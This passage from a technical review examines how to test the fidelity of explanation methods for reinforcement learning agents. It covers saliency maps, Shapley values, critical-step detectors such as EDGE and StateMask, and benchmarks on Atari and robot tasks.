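| Score display | 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ball | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Opponent's paddle | 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only hiding the ball changes the agent's move, yet the noise method ranks the ball last. It scores the opponent's paddle higher because hiding the paddle swaps the values of two actions that the agent was not going to take. Occlusion does not distinguish the ball from the score display. SARFA gives the display no importance because hiding it lowers all the Q-values by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. SARFA would therefore be the wrong method for explaining why the agent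 rates its position highly.

Two general-purpose methods also work by masking. RISE covers the screen with hundreds or thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and deletes random combinations of them. It then fits a simple weighted model to the agent's responses and uses each patch's weight as its score.

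### Shapley values

Hiding one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. Hiding either has no effect, so both score zero. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, avoid this by trying every combination. Let v(C) be the agent's output when it knows only the features in the set C, out of n features. The value of feature i is

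φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. This equals the average change in the output when someone reveals feature i, taken over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The values add up to the difference between the output with everything known and the output with nothing known. Features with identical effects get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets none.

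The formula does not specify how to calculate v(C), since the agent has no defined behaviour when features are missing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the problem with a vehicle that follows the arrows on two road signs. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. With no information, the vehicle is equally likely to be at either sign, so its probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first sign, with both direction and distance known, the probability is 1. The contributions of these two features must add up to the difference of 0.5.

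Suppose the vehicle is given only the distance, 10 miles. One way to fill in the arrow is to draw it from all the recorded states. Half the time this produces a sign that points left and reads 10 miles, which the vehicle never encounters. The probability of turning right stays at 0.5, so the arrow gets all the credit. The other way is to draw only from recorded states with that distance. Every recorded sign that reads 10 miles points right, so the distance alone raises the probability to 1, and the two features get 0.25 each.

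Beechey and colleagues prefer the second way, averaging over states that match the known features, because a network's response to an impossible state is meaningless. They also prove that, among policies that see only the known features, this average is the closest to the original policy in mean squared error. Two years earlier, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) pointed out that studies of agents were using the standard SHAP software, which treats features as independent and so creates impossible states.

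The second way, filling in from matching states, gives the distance half the credit even though this vehicle never uses it, so repainting the number on the sign would not change the turn. These values show which features carry information about the action, which are not necessarily the ones the agent relies on. Beechey and colleagues reply that trained networks use nearly all their inputs to some degree, but someone evaluating fidelity needs to know how much the agent uses each one. Filling in from matching states is still the sounder default, provided nobody reads the result as a prediction of what would happen if one feature changed. Finding that out requires an intervention on the feature itself.

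An attribution depends as much on which output is being explained as on what replaces the unknown features. In a small grid where the best move is always north, Beechey and colleagues attributed the Q-value of moving north. This value is 8 in both squares of the lower row and 9 in both squares of the upper row, so the prediction with no features known is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, so the row gets an attribution of −0.5. Yet knowing the row changes neither the agent's move nor its return. The opposite error occurs in tic-tac-toe when the state value is attributed. Against a perfect opponent the best possible result is a draw, so the state value is always zero and every square gets zero credit, including the two with opposing marks that force the agent to block.

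They therefore separate an agent's behaviour (the probability of an action), its outcome (the return it earns if it must act on partial information in that state) and its prediction (the value it assigns). At the first road sign, the arrow receives credit for the right turn but not for the outcome, because turning left also reaches the destination by an equally long route.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as features are added, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate them. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, they could compute the exact values for comparison, and the estimates' mean squared error fell below 0.01, which still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1. On their largest version, with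 36 features and at least 280 billion states, they could check only that training converged, which they say does not measure accuracy.

They also show one example from this largest game, in which the agent has to find a code of four letters, each A, B or C. Its second, third and fourth guesses show that the code has three Cs and one B, and that the B is in the third or fourth place. The first guess, AACA, settles which place it is. Its clue was that one letter is correct and in the right place. That letter has to be the C in the third place, so the answer is CCCB, which the agent guesses next. Yet the estimated values give the first guess a neutral influence, and Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because they wrongly consider the guess redundant by then. A neutral influence could still be right if the agent ignored the clue and was lucky, but the example is no evidence that the estimates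 are accurate.

### Scrambling the network

Some saliency maps mainly trace the outlines of objects and would look much the same whatever the network had learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for image classifiers that detects this fault. The check has four steps when applied to an agent.

1. Make a map for a state using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make the map again.
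3. Randomise the next layer as well, make another map, and continue back to the first layer.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original, and average over many states.

If the map depends on what the network learned, the similarity should drop sharply as soon as the output layer is random.

Huber and colleagues ran this check in 2021 on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixels, a standard index of structural similarity, and the correlation of the edge patterns in the two maps. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on all three measures, so a high score indicates a resemblance. They also compared each map with the inverse of the original and kept the higher score, so that a reversal of sign would not count as a change.

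Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but probably only because its superpixels come from the screen and stay the same when the weights change. The noise method had a real fault, because its maps changed too little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed the method in two ways. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

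A short calculation helps explain why. Let h and h′ be the activity of the last hidden layer before and after the blur, and W the output weights. The noise score is ½‖W(h − h′)‖². If W has independent random weights with variance σ², then for m actions the expected score is ½mσ²‖h − h′‖². So even with a random output layer, the map still shows roughly how much blurring each patch changes the hidden layer. A score for one action is a signed sum of the hidden changes, and depends much more on the particular weights. Users of the noise method should therefore apply it only to the chosen action.

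The sanity check can be used to reject a method, but passing it gives little evidence that the method marks the right pixels. A program that drew a new random map every time would also pass, because its maps would not resemble one another.

### Uncovering the screen in order of importance

The insertion test examines the ranking itself. Huber and colleagues adapted it from work on image classifiers.

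1. Mask the whole screen.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2 per cent of the screen.
3. Give the result to the agent and record its output for the action it chose on the full screen.
4. Uncover the next 84 pixels and repeat until nothing is masked.
5. Plot the output against the number of pixels uncovered and measure the area under the curve.

If the map is good, the test soon uncovers what the agent needs, so the curve rises quickly and the area under it is large. A deletion test instead masks the most important pixels first, and a good map makes the output fall quickly. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it closely resembles how masking methods make their maps.

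They tracked the Q-value and the advantage, each with two masks, black pixels and random pixels, which gave four versions of the test. Q-values in Ms. Pacman ranged from about 1 in some states to about 50 in others, so they divided each curve by the Q-value on the full screen, which makes every curve end at 1. They left the advantage as it was. Rescaling each curve to run from 0 to 1 would have turned some curves upside down, because the agents sometimes gave a higher value to a fully masked screen than to the real one.

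### The 2021 benchmark

Huber and colleagues knew of no earlier study that computationally compared the fidelity of saliency methods on deep reinforcement learning agents. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pacman, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and tested five methods on 1,000 states from each game. For LIME, they tried three ways of drawing superpixels (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC). They scored random maps for comparison. The table gives the average areas.

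| Game | Output, mask | Occlusion | Noise | SARFA | RISE | LIME (Felz.) | LIME (Quick.) | LIME (SLIC) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | Q-value, random | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| | Advantage, random | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| | Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 2.49 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
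| | Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | Q-value, random | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.53 | −2.21 |
| | Advantage, random | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.70 | −0.54 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| | Q-value, black | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 5.80 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
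| Frostbite | Q-value, random | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| | Advantage, random | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| | Q-value, black | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 5.12 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value, random | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −1.12 | −0.81 | −0.88 | −1.10 |
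| | Advantage, random | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| | Q-value, black | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| | Advantage, black | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The methods beat the random map in 54 of 56 comparisons with black masks but in only 21 of 56 with random masks. When scored on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beats every method, but its lead is only 0.02 in both games, while scores vary by more than 1 from state to state. The random map is therefore not really better, but no method is detectably better than chance in these two cases.

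The best method also depends on the output being explained. With black masks, SARFA scores best on the advantage in three of the four games but poorly on the Q-value. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the score display, though the other methods' maps regularly did. Breakout is an exception to most of these patterns. LIME does best there on most tests, and the results vary more from state to state than in the other games.

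Black masks favour maps that were themselves made with black masks. Huber and colleagues showed this by changing the filler in two methods and leaving everything else alone. These are the scores for Ms. Pacman:

| Map | Output | Test with black mask | Test with random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | Q-value | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion, grey squares | Q-value | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| SARFA, black circles | Advantage | 1.70 | −0.74 |
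| SARFA, blurred circles | Advantage | 0.23 | 1.12 |

Grey occlusion was the best method for the Q-value in one test but worse than a random map in the other. RISE came closest to suiting every test, but it scored far below the best method wherever that method's filler suited the test.

Some of the scores are suspiciously high. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so a map that restored the agent's estimate immediately would score about 1. Occlusion scores 3.08 in Ms. Pacman and 5.65 in Frostbite, so the agent must have rated many partly masked screens well above the real one. One likely reason is that occlusion gives its lowest scores to things whose removal raises the Q-value, such as a nearby ghost. The test uncovers these last, so for most of the test the agent sees a screen that looks safer than the real one. A high score may therefore reflect misleading screens as much as a faithful map.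 Dividing by a Q-value close to zero would also inflate some scores.

The tuning also affected the results. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 settings, scored them with the same insertion tests on ten states, and allowed at most three seconds per map. This limit excluded occlusion with single-pixel patches, which had a combined tuning score of 6.76. The benchmark instead used occlusion with larger patches, which had scored 2.33.

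### XRL-Bench

The 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues at the games company NetEase extends such tests to states that are lists of quantities. It covers four tasks with such states, including CartPole, LunarLander and a commercial basketball game with 520 features, and two with screen images, Breakout and Pong. Its four fidelity metrics differ in which features they disturb and how they disturb them.

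- AIM sets the most important features to zero and counts how often the agent keeps its action. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same to the least important features. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the most important features and measures how far the agent's output moves. Higher is better.
- PGU adds noise to the least important features. Lower is better.

Each score combines the results for every possible number of disturbed features. On CartPole the seven methods scored as follows:

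| Method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 |
| Noise method | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 |
| LIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, the researchers' own method, fits a large group of decision trees to the agent's choices and computes Shapley values for the trees, so it explains a surrogate rather than the agent itself. It ranks first on AIM and AUM but sixth on PGI. Across the four tasks, it wins seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM but only one of the eight on PGI and PGU, while LIME wins none and four respectively. Xiong and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the noise used in PGI and PGU, which they say lacks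 a solid theoretical basis. They may be right, but setting features to zero, as AIM and AUM do, is no better founded. In CartPole, a zero describes a real condition, such as an upright pole or a cart standing still in the centre, rather than missing information.

XRL-Bench has no random baseline, but its results can still be compared with chance. If a method ranked the features at random, AIM and AUM would be equal on average, because both would disturb random sets of features. SARFA and LIME do worse than chance on CartPole, as do all the methods except TabularSHAP in the game Flappy Bird. If anything, this comparison favors the methods, because Xiong and colleagues ranked features both by raw score and by absolute size and reported the better result.

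On Pong, the test itself seems to fail. Even when it blacks out the pixels that a method ranks as unimportant, the agent keeps its action only 15 to 17 per cent of the time, about as often as if it picked one of six actions at random. The masks apparently disrupt the agent so badly that the ranking of the pixels hardly matters.

Better evidence for TabularSHAP comes from a fighting game in which computer-controlled players kept attacking twice before using a special skill that should have followed the first attack. The attribution pointed to a feature that marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and after they fixed it, the players learned the right sequence. This is only one case, but the fix confirmed what the attribution had indicated.

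### Why the metrics disagree

Suppose an agent moves right when 10a + b is above 0.5, and in the current state a = 0.01 and b = 1. Setting b to zero reduces the sum from 1.1 to 0.1 and changes the action, while setting a to zero reduces it only to 1.0 and doesn't. But adding 0.1 to a raises the sum by 1, and adding 0.1 to b raises it by only 0.1. A zero-masking test will therefore give a higher score to an explanation that names b, and a noise test will give a higher score to one that names a. Both results are correct, since the agent is moving right because b is large but is most sensitive to small changes in a.

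In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such conflicts are built into the metrics. Their smallest example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time reduces the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions using three published criteria. Infidelity measures how far an attribution's scores are from the actual changes in output. Sufficiency is the loss of output when only the two highest-scoring features remain, and comprehensiveness is the loss when those two are removed.

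| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature individually. But the features interact, and the two it ranks highest produce an output of only 1 without the others.

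Shanklin and colleagues break a metric down into the altered inputs it uses, the response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. They group the insertion test with sufficiency, because both test whether the marked features are enough to support the output, and PGI with comprehensiveness, because both test whether disturbing the marked features changes it. An attribution is only a list of numbers, so it does not specify which of these two properties the marked features are supposed to have. They conclude that the appropriate metric must depend on what the explanation is used for.

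Their analysis concerns prediction models, where the output to explain is usually obvious. With an agent, the evaluator also has to choose the output. Huber's results for the Q-value and the advantage differ because they explain different things, so a better metric would not make them agree. The conflict between the rankings under black and random masks looks more like a measurement problem, because hardly anyone who looks at a saliency map wants to know what matters compared with a black screen.

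### Choosing an output and a mask

The evaluator should track the advantage or the action's probability to explain why an agent chose one action over another, and the Q-value to explain why it rates its position as good or bad. The saliency map has to be made for the same output that the evaluator tracks, or the test will penalise the method for explaining a different output.

If a DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the state value equals that Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action on the full screen is always zero. Subtracting either the average Q-value of all the actions or the second-highest Q-value from the chosen action's Q-value gives a more useful measure.

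A good mask produces inputs that the agent might encounter and carries no meaning of its own. When the input is a list of quantities, the missing values can be filled in from recorded states that match the visible values, or nearly match them if exact matches are rare. Screens are harder to mask well. Many Atari games have a black background, so a black patch makes an object vanish, whereas a screen of random pixels resembles nothing in the game. This is a reason to trust black masks more in these games, but a saliency map made with black masks should also be tested with other masks. Removing or moving whole objects avoids much of this difficulty.

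The contrast the reader has in mind can also guide the choice of comparison. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the reasons American lenders must give when they refuse credit. They argue for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, not with someone far above the threshold, because the applicant wants to know what fell short. By the same reasoning, when a Pong agent moves up, the best comparison may be a similar state in which it would have stayed still.

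They also show where Shapley values can mislead such a reader. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so the lender's two main reasons will be the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy borrowing would remove all 4 points, more than any other single change.

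Whatever mask is used, the evaluator should record the agent's output when the whole input is masked and score random maps under the same conditions. A map that highlights everything that moves, without using the network, would be a harder baseline to beat than random maps. The evaluator should tune each method's settings on episodes that are not used in the final test.

Researchers need to make all these choices before anyone sees the scores, because each of the seven methods scores highest of the seven in at least one of the 16 rows of the 2021 benchmark. The noise method does so only on the advantage in Frostbite with random masks, where a random map scores even higher.

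## Testing explanations that pick out critical moments

Some methods identify the steps that decided an episode's outcome, whereas a saliency map explains a single decision. To test these methods, an evaluator replaces the agent's actions at those steps and measures how much the return changes, much as masking part of the screen tests a saliency map.

### How three methods find the moments

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, scores each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values,

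I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

and shows the user short clips around the highest-scoring states. If the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this gap equals the weight that VIPER gives the state.

The gap measures the effect of one wrong action followed by normal play. An agent with plenty of time to reach the ball can recover from any single mistake, so the gap may be small at every step toward the ball, even though a series of mistakes would lose the point.

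In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues used recorded episodes instead of Q-values. They trained a three-stage model to predict an episode's final reward. First, a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order, summarises each state and action. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each summary into a single number. Finally, the model multiplies each step's number by a weight, which shows how important the step is, and adds up the results.

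In the main version of EDGE, the weights depend on a step's position in the game, not on what happened at that step. EDGE uses separate weights for wins and losses but otherwise picks out the same step numbers in every game. That may work in Pong if most points unfold alike, but it is poorly suited to a card game, where every deal is different.

A step can also help predict the result without having caused it. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the model predicted the winner in 99.9 per cent of test episodes of Pong. But the last frames probably show the ball passing a paddle, which reveals the winner when it is too late for the agent to change the result.

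Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, experimented on the agent directly. Their second network, the mask, looks at each state and either lets the agent act or substitutes a random action. They trained it to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(agent)|,

where η is the expected return, with a bonus for substituting more often. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone.

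Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.2 per cent on average. A mask that never replaced any actions would score a perfect 0, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The bonus is meant to prevent that, but the researchers set it to zero in five of the games, including CartPole, where the difference was 0.00 per cent. Readers need to know what share of the actions the mask replaced to interpret these figures.

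Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that effects can cancel out. If the mask replaces both a good move and a bad one in the same episode, the return may stay the same, so neither step would look critical.

### Replacing the actions

Guo and colleagues introduced the usual test, and the StateMask researchers adopted it. With a random comparison added, it goes as follows.

1. Record an episode of L steps and rank the steps by importance.
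2. Take the top-ranked steps (10 to 40 per cent of the episode in the StateMask experiments) and find the longest unbroken run among them. Call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
5. Let the agent finish the episode, and compare the final reward with the original one.
6. Do the same with a randomly placed run of l steps.
7. Repeat for several hundred episodes.

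Both papers compare the fidelity of explanation methods with one another, but not with random runs. The random runs are needed because random actions can do damage at almost any point. For instance, a walking robot may fall over whenever its motors receive random commands.

Replaying recorded actions works only if the game repeats exactly. Otherwise the evaluator has to save and restore the simulator's state, and even an undisturbed continuation may then end differently. If an agent wins 80 per cent of the time from some state, two continuations will have different results 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The evaluator should therefore also run continuations in which the agent keeps control throughout, to measure how much the result varies without any intervention.

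In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues also describe a reverse test, in which the evaluator disturbs only the steps ranked unimportant and expects little change.

### The fidelity score

The StateMask paper defines the score as

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the change in reward and d_max is the largest change possible. Higher is better. Guo and colleagues used the same formula with the sign reversed, so in their paper lower is better.

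Suppose a Pong episode is a single point that lasts 200 steps and is worth 1 if the agent wins it and 0 if it loses. The agent won, and an explanation names a run of 10 steps. In 100 replays with random actions during those steps, the agent wins 40 times, so the average change is 0.6. With natural logarithms, the score is

ln(0.6 / 1) − ln(10 / 200) = −0.51 + 3.00 = 2.48.

When the disturbed runs of 10 steps are placed at random, the agent wins 90 times. The average change in reward is 0.1, and the score is 0.69. Disturbing the steps the explanation picks out therefore loses six times as much reward as disturbing random ones. This ratio is easier to interpret than either score.

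This example averages the change in reward before taking the logarithm. The 2021 and 2023 papers define the score for one episode and then average the scores. In a game where the reward is either 0 or 1, scoring each episode separately fails whenever the result stays the same, because d is then 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity.

The score also favours short runs of steps. Suppose one method selects a run of 20 of the 200 steps, and disturbing them loses the point 90 per cent of the time. Another selects a run of 2 steps, and disturbing them loses the point 15 per cent of the time. The scores are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 15 = 2.71, so the second method wins even though its steps seldom decide the point. The length of the run depends on how closely a method's top steps cluster, so a method whose top steps are scattered may be judged on a single step.

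*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) slides a fixed-width window along the episode and tests the position with the highest average importance. Every method is then tested on a stretch of the same length, so the comparison depends only on the change in reward.

### Results from 2021 and 2023

EDGE had the best fidelity overall in the 2021 comparison, which covered Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty kick.

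Guo and colleagues also used each method to find the 30 step numbers that were most often critical in 2,000 won episodes, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, this cut the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps, compared with 20 to 30 for the four other methods. In the robot games, the reduction with EDGE was only one or two points larger than with the next-best method. Each result came from three runs. EDGE's advantage was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in all four Pong comparisons but in only three of the eight robot comparisons.

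In 2023, StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games. The researchers reported those scores only in a plot, but they gave exact numbers for a similar experiment. In it, they made the agent act randomly at the 10 per cent of steps that each method ranked highest. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, for the eight games with a winner.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
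|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.5 | −24.6 | −28.3 | −28.4 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.3 | −8.1 | −4.4 | −17.2 |
| Breakthrough (board game) | −6.5 | −18.0 | −18.9 | −88.7 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 | −29.9 |

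StateMask's lead is large in Pong and Breakthrough but no larger than the variation between runs in Kick-And-Defend, Connect 4 and StarCraft II. EDGE does well in Pong and has almost no effect in DouDizhu, as expected of a method that selects fixed step numbers.

These results do not measure how good HIGHLIGHTS is. The paper cites it as a source for Value-max, but Value-max ranks states by V(s), not by the gap between Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses. A high state value often means the agent is about to win whatever it does, which would explain why disturbing those states in Pong changed almost nothing. LazyMDP, which uses the best Q-value minus the average Q-value, is closer to HIGHLIGHTS.

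When the researchers disturbed 30 per cent of the steps, the StarCraft II win rate fell by 97 points whichever of the four methods chose the steps. With that much disturbance, the choice of steps no longer mattered, and disturbing random steps might have lowered the win rate just as much.

StateMask also had an advantage like that of saliency maps made and tested with black masks. It learned at which steps random actions have little effect on the outcome, and the test then inserted random actions. This is a fair test of what the method is meant to find, but StateMask's lead might shrink if the actions were replaced in another way.

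### Other kinds of replacement

More recent work has changed what replaces the agent's action. *CARL* (2025) resampled actions in 294 states for a language-model agent that searches for answers to questions. In more than half of the states, this had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10 per cent, the effect was large, with a standard deviation in reward above 0.4. If critical states are that rare, randomly chosen steps will usually miss them, so a good method should easily beat random selection.

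*DiVeR* (2026) used 500 saved states from simulated robot tasks. From each state, the researchers tried several actions proposed by the robot's policy, let the policy finish the task, and estimated the chance of success after each action. They used these estimates to check an importance score that takes less compute and is based on how much the proposed actions differ. An evaluator could check HIGHLIGHTS, EDGE or StateMask in the same way. This test measures the consequences in each state separately, so the result does not depend on how the top-ranked steps cluster.

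*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary to find the most harmful change to an action within a small limit. A state is critical if such a change would probably turn success into failure.

The choice of replacement can change whether a state counts as critical. When a car is on a straight road beside a cliff, a random turn of the wheel could be fatal, so the state is critical under random replacement. If the agent only steers almost straight, resampling its own actions will show no effect. Whether the worst small change is fatal may depend on the width of the road. Studies should report which replacement they used, and random actions are a poor choice for learning about mistakes the agent might actually make.

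### Retraining from the named steps

*RICE* uses critical moments to improve an agent that has stopped learning. The simulator starts some training episodes from the state that the explanation ranks as most critical in a recent game, and the rest from the beginning. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues take greater improvement with one explanation than with others as a sign that the explanation is better.

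The retraining experiments included the comparison with random steps that the fidelity tests lacked. The table gives the agent's average score before retraining and after retraining from either randomly selected states or the states selected by RICE's mask. The last column shows the gain from random states as a share of the gain from the mask's states.

| Task | Before | Random states | Mask's states | Share of gain |
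|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d (robot) | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Evading malware detection | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |
| Driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | None (score fell) |

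On the four robot tasks, most of the improvement came from the extra training, the varied starting states and the exploration bonus. A reader who saw only the scores before and after would have credited all of it to the explanation. On the other four tasks, the mask's choices helped much more than random ones, so its ranking contains useful information.

Even that advantage does not prove fidelity, because the best states to practise from may not be the ones that decided the episode. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may already play a decisive step perfectly, in which case it has nothing to learn there. The agent may also learn a skill it needs elsewhere by practising from a state that made no difference to the recorded episode.

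The design of RICE's mask is another reason for caution. The mask is trained to keep the return as high as possible while replacing many actions with random ones, on the assumption that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. But a random action may well be better where a flawed agent blunders. The mask will then replace the blunder and rank that step as unimportant, even though it most needs explaining. In the earlier StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues tested nearly the same design on four weak agents and found that its fidelity was poor. In *RICE*, they report that the new mask's fidelity is comparable to StateMask's.

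Retraining can also fail to improve an agent when the explanation is good. With the same mask, starting every episode from the critical states lowered the driving score from 10.3 to 7.6, while mixing in ordinary starts raised it to 17.0. Guo and colleagues instead repaired agents by trying random actions at the critical steps of lost games and storing those that led to a win. With the same explanation in Pong, 20 tries per lost game raised the win rate by 4.8 points, but 30 raised it by only 0.8. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a language model supplies both the critical states and corrected actions, so the corrections could help even if the model chose the states badly.

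An evaluator who uses retraining as evidence should keep the training method and budget fixed and change only the starting states. The random states should come from the same stages of the episode as the states identified as critical. Otherwise, an explanation method could outperform random selection just by favouring late states, where the reward is close and learning is easier.

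## Testing what an explanation claims by changing the state

An explanation that a Pong agent ignores the ball implies that the agent will make the same move wherever the ball is. An evaluator can test this by moving the ball and running the agent again. Such an intervention can show that a single claim is false, whereas an agreement rate gives one score to the whole explanation.

Greydanus and colleagues made the Pong claim about an agent whose saliency maps marked little besides its own paddle. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) lists it among 46 published claims of this kind. An evaluator could test it in four steps.

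1. State the claim precisely: the agent's move does not depend on where the ball is.
2. Choose an edit and write down the expected action before running anything. Here the edit moves the ball from above the paddle to below it, and the agent should make the same move as before. The ball has to shift in all four frames of the state, because shifting it in the last frame alone would also give it an impossible speed.
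3. Run the agent on the edited state and record its action.
4. Repeat this in many states, count how often the expectation was right, and compare the result with a control edit.

A control edit is necessary because agents sometimes react erratically to any change in the game. Suppose an explanation is that the ball matters, and moving the ball changes the agent's action in 40 of 100 states. If changing a similar number of pixels in the score display changes the action in 35 of them, the result is weak evidence that the ball matters. A claim that something does not matter needs a control edit that should change the action, such as moving the agent's own paddle. If that edit has no effect either, the test is too insensitive to support the claim.

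Comparing an explanation against an easy control proves little. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) explained a simulated driver's decisions by editing its training record instead of its state. In all 47 decisions examined, removing a few bad experiences, often just one, changed the driver's choice, while removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the record never changed it. But this driver stored its values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action, so experiences from elsewhere could hardly have mattered. A harder control, which removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed.

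### How researchers were using saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. For every claim, the papers took the bright areas of a map to be what the agent was focusing on, and for 40 they also used this to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

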